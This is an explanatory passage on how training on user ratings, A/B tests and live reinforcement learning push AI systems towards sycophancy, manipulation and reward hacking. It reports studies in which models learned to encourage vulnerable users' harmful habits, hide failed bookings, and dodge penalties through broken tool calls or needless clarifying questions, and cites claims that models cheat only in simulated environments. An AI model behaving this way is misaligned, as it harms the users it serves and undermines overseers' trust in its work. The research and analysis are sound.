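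A weak preference among raters can have a large effect after training. When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in how validating they were, the more validating one won 59% of the time. Under the reward-model formula from the first section, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36. If every validating answer earns that bonus and 10% of answers are validating at the start, training raises their share to 14% with the penalty at t = 1 and to 80% at t = 0.1. Real rewards are less uniform, so these figures only illustrate how much the effect depends on the penalty.

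### When does training amplify agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when rewards vary from answer to answer. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the reference model's answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't. In the idealised formula, training makes agreement more common if and only if

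average of e^{r/t} among agreeing answers > average of e^{r/t} among the rest.

When the penalty is large, this depends on which group has the higher average reward. When the penalty is small, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the rest earn 5. The agreeing answers average only 0.5. If they start at 10% of all answers, training with a large penalty (t = 10) reduces their share slightly, to 9.7%. Training with a small penalty (t = 1) raises it to 39%, because it strongly favors the few agreeing answers that earn 5. A developer who saw agreement fall under gentle training therefore couldn't safely assume that stronger training would reduce it further.

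The size of the change also depends on how mixed the model's answers are before training. If the model almost always corrects users' false beliefs, it produces few answers agreeing with them for training to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the people who compare answers. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward whenever the average log-odds is positive. This average can be negative even when most people prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose people compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction, preferring nine of them 55% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is then −0.28, so the correction has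 the higher reward on average.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

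The same condition may help explain two seemingly conflicting results in earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. Selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model made one model less likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, but Claude 2 itself became more likely to repeat them during its RL training. The condition depends on the starting model's answers as well as on the reward, so one reward model can push two models in opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of RL, which suggests that pre-training and SFT contributed to it.

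User ratings may be more biased than annotators' ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people favour answers that match their own beliefs, so the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as is always the case with a thumbs-up. They don't test this conjecture. Their mathematical results also depend on unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no real training run achieves.

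### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied whether a model trained on user feedback would go beyond flattery and learn to deceive and manipulate people. They built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written mostly by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used language models to play the users.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
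| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket, hotel or restaurant, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | A view on a contested issue | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

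The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on both with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad, then repeated the process with the new model. Each round therefore used conversations from the latest version of the model (on-policy data), as in a product that retrains on its own traffic.

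In three of the four settings, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In the therapy setting, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for her gambling by selling medication from work, and advised her on how to avoid detection. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

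At first, every simulated user rewarded answers that encouraged harmful habits, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most users independent-minded and a minority easily swayed, and recorded these traits in a profile that the model could read. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

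The reward formula helps explain why such a small group was enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the user's profile. A bonus that only vulnerable users give changes the answers to those users, and in the ideal case the change is just as large whether they make up 2% of the population or all of it. Real training needs enough examples for the model to learn the difference between the groups, but that difference doesn't have to be obvious. In one variation, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use colour to tell them apart. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model had to use their replies to distinguish them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

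*Standard tests did not detect most of this.* The researchers ran the trained models on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on easily swayed users. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were easily swayed, the scores matched those of the original model. The tests asked quiz questions and requested feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics, so they were unlikely to trigger behaviour that depended on a vulnerable user's profile.

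As a safeguard, the team first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's test scores, which made the model look safer than it was for the people at risk.

They also had GPT-4o-mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming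 that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. The judge often missed this subtler tactic, even though it had access to the failed booking attempt and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive.

Williams and colleagues also asked one of the therapy models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it's weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

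### How far the results apply to real users

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments. The booking tool never worked, and in the advice setting harmful choices always turned out well for the simulated user. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They defend the set-up mainly with the 2% result, because the danger remains if even a few real users reward harmful answers in this way.

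Evidence from real people supports parts of the argument. Cheng and colleagues confirm that people give higher ratings to advice that affirms them, even when it makes them less willing to put things right. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions. OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update it withdrew for sycophancy. The side effects that Han and colleagues measured at Meta were much milder than any in the simulations, but the team combined heart reactions with other rewards and trained for only one cycle.

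Profiles also affect models without this training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This makes it more plausible that a model could adapt its flattery to individual users, but it doesn't show that user ratings cause the effect. None of these studies repeats the targeting experiment with real users.

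### The case for using ratings

Ratings cost the developer almost nothing and come from the people the product is meant to serve. Users often know things that a paid annotator can't see in a transcript. A programmer finds out whether the suggested code runs on their own machine, and a traveller learns at the hotel desk whether the reservation exists. An annotator who reads only the chatbot's confident confirmation may mark it as a good answer even if the reservation doesn't exist. Asking users for a rating once they know the outcome would capture some of this information, which an immediate thumbs-up misses.

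Annotators' ratings have faults too. Crowd-workers also favoured validating answers in HH-RLHF, and Sharma and colleagues' annotators struggled to spot convincing falsehoods. One advantage of using annotators is that the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but it can't adapt to each annotator as it can to a user with a profile.

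AI judges don't remove the problem of sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than the same model trained with instructions that played those values down. The team chose values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, so typical instructions may do less harm.

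A developer can also learn from ratings without using them as a reward. Experts can review low-rated conversations and decide whether the model failed or merely told someone something unwelcome. This works best for failures that users notice. It would catch the missing hotel reservation but probably miss flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

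## Why did A/B tests favour a ChatGPT update that was withdrawn within days?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company published its own account a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a longer account that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

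### From candidates to rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI confirms only that the people who tried the model seemed to like it. Its account does not give the size or length of the test, or the margin by which HH led.

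The last check was a hands-on trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the reporters that HH "felt off", was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers sensed the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing and some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results, but neither confirms this.

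In each account, OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against good test results and decided to launch. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI says its staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

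The A/B result could be accurate despite the backlash. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the *most vocal* users hated the update, and those users may differ from average ones. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, so someone whose business plan is warmly praised may believe the praise. Once thousands of people compare screenshots, they can see that the model praises every plan.

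### How small changes added up

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier chats. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward based on users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy. Memory can also make it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

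The formula for agreeable and plain answers in the previous section shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. In an invented example, the primary reward favours plain answers by 1 point, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points towards agreeable ones. Before training, 10% of answers are agreeable, and the penalty weight t is 0.2.

| Changes included | Net bonus for agreeable answers | Share of agreeable answers after training |
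|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.07% |
| One | −0.6 | 0.55% |
| Two | −0.2 | 3.9% |
| All three | +0.2 | 23% |

A team that tests each change separately finds about one agreeable answer in 180, so it has little reason to worry. The third change affects the reward no more than the first, but combined with the earlier changes it is enough to shift the model towards agreeable answers.

OpenAI and its staff have also emphasised other causes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH's ingredients concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites public remarks by two employees. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model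 designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Training may therefore not explain all of the flattery. None of these accounts describes an experiment that removed one ingredient at a time, which would show how much each contributed.

OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour had generally looked good, but they included no launch test for sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec discourages it. The only warning came from testers' impressions, which conflicted with A/B metrics that flattery can raise.

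### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that OpenAI described as "more balanced". However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that the company didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, also describes the restored version as sycophantic.

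The same report suggests a possible source of the earlier flattery. People involved in the training told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If that began before March, user preferences had been shaping the model well before OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward.

The rollback replaced the withdrawn update, HH, with the previous version, GG, but didn't undo any earlier changes. GG was the natural standard for judging HH, but it had itself changed over time, and any flattery it had already picked up would have looked normal in the comparison. Neither account measures how far GG had moved from the GPT-4o of 2024, so the size of that drift is unknown.

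### What the A/B test could not show

Because A/B tests assign users to versions at random, a difference between large groups that exceeds chance variation almost certainly comes from the versions themselves. Users probably did prefer HH, but the test couldn't show why they preferred it or whether it was good for them.

Search engines had met this problem long before chatbots. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. To find a better metric, the team split the monthly total into three factors:

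searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session.

An A/B test can't measure the first factor, because the experimenter decides how many people are in each group. The third should fall, provided people still find what they were looking for. The team recommended the second, sessions per user, as the key metric to increase because satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on A/B tests, explains that Bing, too, uses more than one metric, weighing revenue against sessions per user and several other measures of users' experience.

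ChatGPT's daily return rate is similar to sessions per user, so OpenAI was tracking the sort of metric that Kohavi and colleagues recommend. That metric can expose a bug like Bing's, because people notice useless results and eventually go elsewhere. It is less useful for detecting flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that affirmed them.

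A test that lasts days also can't detect a dependence that takes months to develop, and OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve". Longer tests help detect slow effects, but they don't always give more precise estimates. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics did not shrink as an experiment ran on and more users joined.

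Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a test group of 100,000. The estimate dates from six months after the April update and counts people with these signs whether or not the chatbot caused them. OpenAI warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve.

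If all 70 stopped using ChatGPT, the group's daily return rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. When about half of the users return on a given day, chance alone typically makes two groups of 100,000 differ by about 0.2 points, so nobody would notice the loss.

Counting these people directly is difficult too. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else would flag 63 people correctly and about 500 by mistake. If a new version doubled the number of people in crisis, the number flagged would rise from about 563 to 626, a difference that could still be due to chance. In any case, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

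People in difficulty may even raise the return rate. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more, but a return metric counts their visits as successes either way.

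### Choosing the best candidate, round after round

A developer who runs A/B tests repeatedly and keeps each winner can shift a trait a long way, even if the metric is only loosely related to that trait. The calculation below illustrates this and is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

In each round, the developer builds five candidates and releases the one that scores highest on some metric, such as daily return. The candidates' scores and their levels of a trait, such as flattery, both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.2 between them. The trait therefore accounts for only 4% of the variation in the metric. Nobody would spot such a weak relationship by looking at five candidates per round.

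On average, the best of five scores 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected change in the trait is the correlation multiplied by that lead:

0.2 × 1.16 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations per round.

If each new set of five candidates varies just as widely around the previous winner, the expected change is the same every round and adds up to 2.3 standard deviations after ten rounds. Only about 1% of the original candidates would have shown that much of the trait. Choosing from ten candidates instead of five raises the expected change per round to 0.31 standard deviations.

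Chance makes this hard to see in any single product. The winner's level of the trait is mostly random, so after one round it exceeds the starting level only 59% of the time. This rises to 77% after ten rounds and 93% after forty, because the effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random part grows only with the square root.

The shift accumulates only if each winner becomes the starting point for the next set of candidates. A developer who always went back to the same original model would stay at about 0.23, no matter how many updates came out. Measurement error also slows the shift, because it weakens the correlation between the measured score and the trait. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, ten rounds would take about two years. No one has published the correlation between flattery and return rates among OpenAI's candidates.

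### Products built for engagement

Some companies have pursued engagement openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes early work at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company's model wrote four replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to send. This changed the behaviour users saw without changing the chatbot's own parameters.

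The team trained one reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. It tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users returning on day 30 |
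|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Yet Chai normally screened new reward models by conversation length over about 12 hours, and gave a 30-day test only to those that beat the previous best. Under that rule, Chai would probably have dropped the second model early, even though it kept users twice as effectively as the first. Irvine and colleagues treated retention as the goal and didn't measure whether the favoured replies were more flattering or whether people benefited from them. They planned to complete the feedback loop by training both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

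The closest evidence on side effects comes from a simulation of competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

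After training with text feedback, the models beat their untrained selves in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the task and model. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content and flagged these shares:

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
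| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell. One model described a watch case as silicone, which had no basis in the product description. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four sales pitches in a thousand, and its pitches barely became more persuasive.

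The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained only on winning pitches and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by age, income and similar details instead of short biographies, only part of the pattern held. Averaged over both models and training methods, populism and misrepresentation still rose by nearly a fifth relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

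The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and they chose the one from the trained version of Llama 56% of the time. This confirms that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but it doesn't establish that the harms do. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can check claims and punish a seller for a false one, whereas their simulated customers had nothing to check claims against.

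### What return rates get right

OpenAI defends its attention to return visits in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), arguing that when people come back daily, weekly or monthly, it shows they find the product useful enough to return to. It says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Chai's results lend this some support, since the reward model designed to favour replies people would accept kept more users than the one designed to favour longer conversations. A chatbot that gives wrong answers to practical questions should also lose users over time.

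There is also good reason not to let expert instinct routinely overrule test results, because specialists are often wrong about what users will like. Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. But Model Behavior's objection to HH was that it flattered people, and the team's members could have expected users to enjoy that, so a favourable A/B result did not address their concern.

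GPT-4o's later history shows how closely the benefits and harms can be linked. When OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about its eventual retirement. Families of users who had died were suing the company, and Altman said in October that some users loved the model while it was harming others. To Vima's report attributes both effects to the model's tendency to build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. By the time OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, or roughly 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026).

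The commercial pressure behind the metric continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

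## What happens when a system adapts to live use within hours?

OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came months apart. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains some of its models on live use several times a day. Ten rounds of updates would take about two years at OpenAI's pace and just over two days at Cursor's fastest pace, although each of Cursor's rounds probably changes the model much less.

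### A reward for knowing when to stay silent

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

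0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that users would reject. For example, if users used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

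### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a user's computer closely, but the user is much harder to imitate. In March 2026 the company described an additional method, "real-time RL", that learns from people at work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

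1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model.
2. Its software converts users' responses into reward signals.
3. Training uses those rewards to adjust all of the model's weights, another word for its parameters.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions. One of them, CursorBench, contains ambiguous tasks from real Cursor sessions that involve several files, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation.
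5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (waiting time) fell by 10.3%. The company published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

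An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than an immediate thumbs-up, because the user has had time to run the code. But the share of edits that stay would also rise if the agent stopped attempting difficult ones, and at one point Composer began to avoid them.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Both models learn by a policy gradient method, a form of RL based on the formula

gradient of average reward = average of [r(x) × gradient of log p(x)],

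where p(x) is the probability that the model gives response x, r(x) is its reward, and a gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The average on the right must run over responses from the model in training. Once an update changes the model, the old responses no longer come from the right source.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A model asks a question half of the time, which earns 0.5, and makes an edit the other half, which earns 1. With fresh data, the total push towards asking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the total push towards editing is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the model correctly shifts towards editing.

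Now suppose the data come from an older version that asked questions 90% of the time. The push towards asking becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the push towards editing becomes only 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Training makes the worse response more common because the old data contain more of it. A developer can correct this by giving more weight to responses that the current model produces more often than the old one did, but a few rare examples then dominate the result and make it noisier.

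Cursor's live rewards are already noisy and need large batches, so the company tries to keep its data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor accepts some delay in simulated training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the weights may change while a simulated session is still running. He estimates the loss at perhaps a few percent and considers it well worth accepting to avoid leaving half of the computing capacity idle. Most users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but live training may face longer delays in future because Cursor expects agents to work for several hours between responses.

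### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. In the formula above, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. If success earned 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a success chance of p would earn 2p − 1 on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. In those cases, an invalid call would score higher on average than a real attempt.

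Nothing rewarded broken calls directly, but each penalty for a failed attempt made valid attempts at similar tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In its account, the company does not say what revealed the problem. It fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. A data-cleaning rule had accidentally given Composer an option similar to Tab's silence, which earned zero reward by design.

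In the second case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. A single conversation would not necessarily reveal the fault, since a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Cursor caught it by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention.

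Cursor changed the reward function to stabilise the rate but did not publish the new formula. One possible fix is to penalise each question. With a penalty of 0.2 in the example above, editing would have a higher expected reward than asking whenever its chance of success exceeded 40%, instead of 50%.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time RL increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. They argue that it also makes reward hacking harder to miss, because real users want to get their work done and will object, whereas in a simulation cheating just produces a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking arises because rewards often fail to capture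 what users want.

Their argument holds only if users notice the fault and the reward records their reaction. Users could presumably see that a task with a broken tool call had failed, but Cursor had discarded those examples. Any irritation at needless questions evidently did not outweigh the penalties Composer avoided by asking them, and the company's monitoring caught the problem. Users don't notice some other faults at all. If someone keeps an edit that contains a security flaw, a reward based on whether edits are kept counts it as a success. Users may also welcome a harmful answer, as the simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

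Shortcuts can also be caught in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and sometimes recovered the missing information from leftover files. Automated monitoring tools caught this without help from users. Real use still has one advantage. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital's podcast that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and use tricks only in the simulation. He gave no figures for how often this happens.

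### A small model that learns overnight

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can't see the outcome and when the system misreads their reactions. The study used Qwen3 models small enough to run on a phone. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night, training updated a small set of added parameters using the attempts a judge had accepted.

The first tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Kongsilp scored the models from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks kept out of training. The table compares judges over 14 days. The simulated user could see the outcome and reacted plainly to it.

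| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 | Course |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | Reached 62 by day 7 and stayed there |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 | Rose unevenly, with final scores from 14 to 61 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 | Reached 55 by day 7, then fell |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 | Reached 45 by day 7, then fell |
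| Nothing (no training) | 14 | Stayed near its starting level |

In longer runs, models that judged themselves with the help of the user's words averaged 5 after a year, while the one model trained on true outcomes still scored 61. The choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, because with every other judge, the model also retried failed tasks and was trained on the resulting pairs.

Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to interpret users' reactions, and made the simulated users more realistic. Some now thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left without buying anything. One version of the interpreting model misclassified this politeness as success, and scores in three of five runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. A revised version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of recorded polite complaints and give-ups as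 success, down from 15.8%. The test wasn't independent, because the instructions used to build the revised version contained an example almost identical to one of the recorded reactions.

With the revised reader, four of five models scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. They were learning from about two attempts a day, while models trained on true outcomes learned from more than 20. Kongsilp did not establish whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

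The models had a narrow skill to learn, which was completing a purchase. Untrained models did this in only 19% of test tasks, and after two weeks of learning from true outcomes they did it in 99%, without choosing better products. A collapsed model had mostly stopped buying. The narrowness of the skill may explain why so few lessons could determine whether a run succeeded. Seven of the 20 models trained with a separate reader learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3.

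*The results were worse when users couldn't check the work.* In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done its job. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. With training on customers' reactions, the success rate of the larger model (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. With training on true outcomes, it fell from 23% to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of that training came from airline tasks. On airline tasks alone, the success rate rose from 28% to 35% with true outcomes and fell from 25% to 2% with customers' reactions. Kongsilp ran each condition only three times and did not include an untrained model for comparison over the same period.

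A programmer who runs Composer's code can judge it much as the shop's customer can judge a purchase, but one who accepts code with a hidden security flaw is closer to the airline customer. Cursor also learns from billions of tokens at a time, so one misleading reaction should matter far less than it did on Kongsilp's first nights, though larger batches don't help when most users make the same mistake.

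### Loops that leave the weights unchanged

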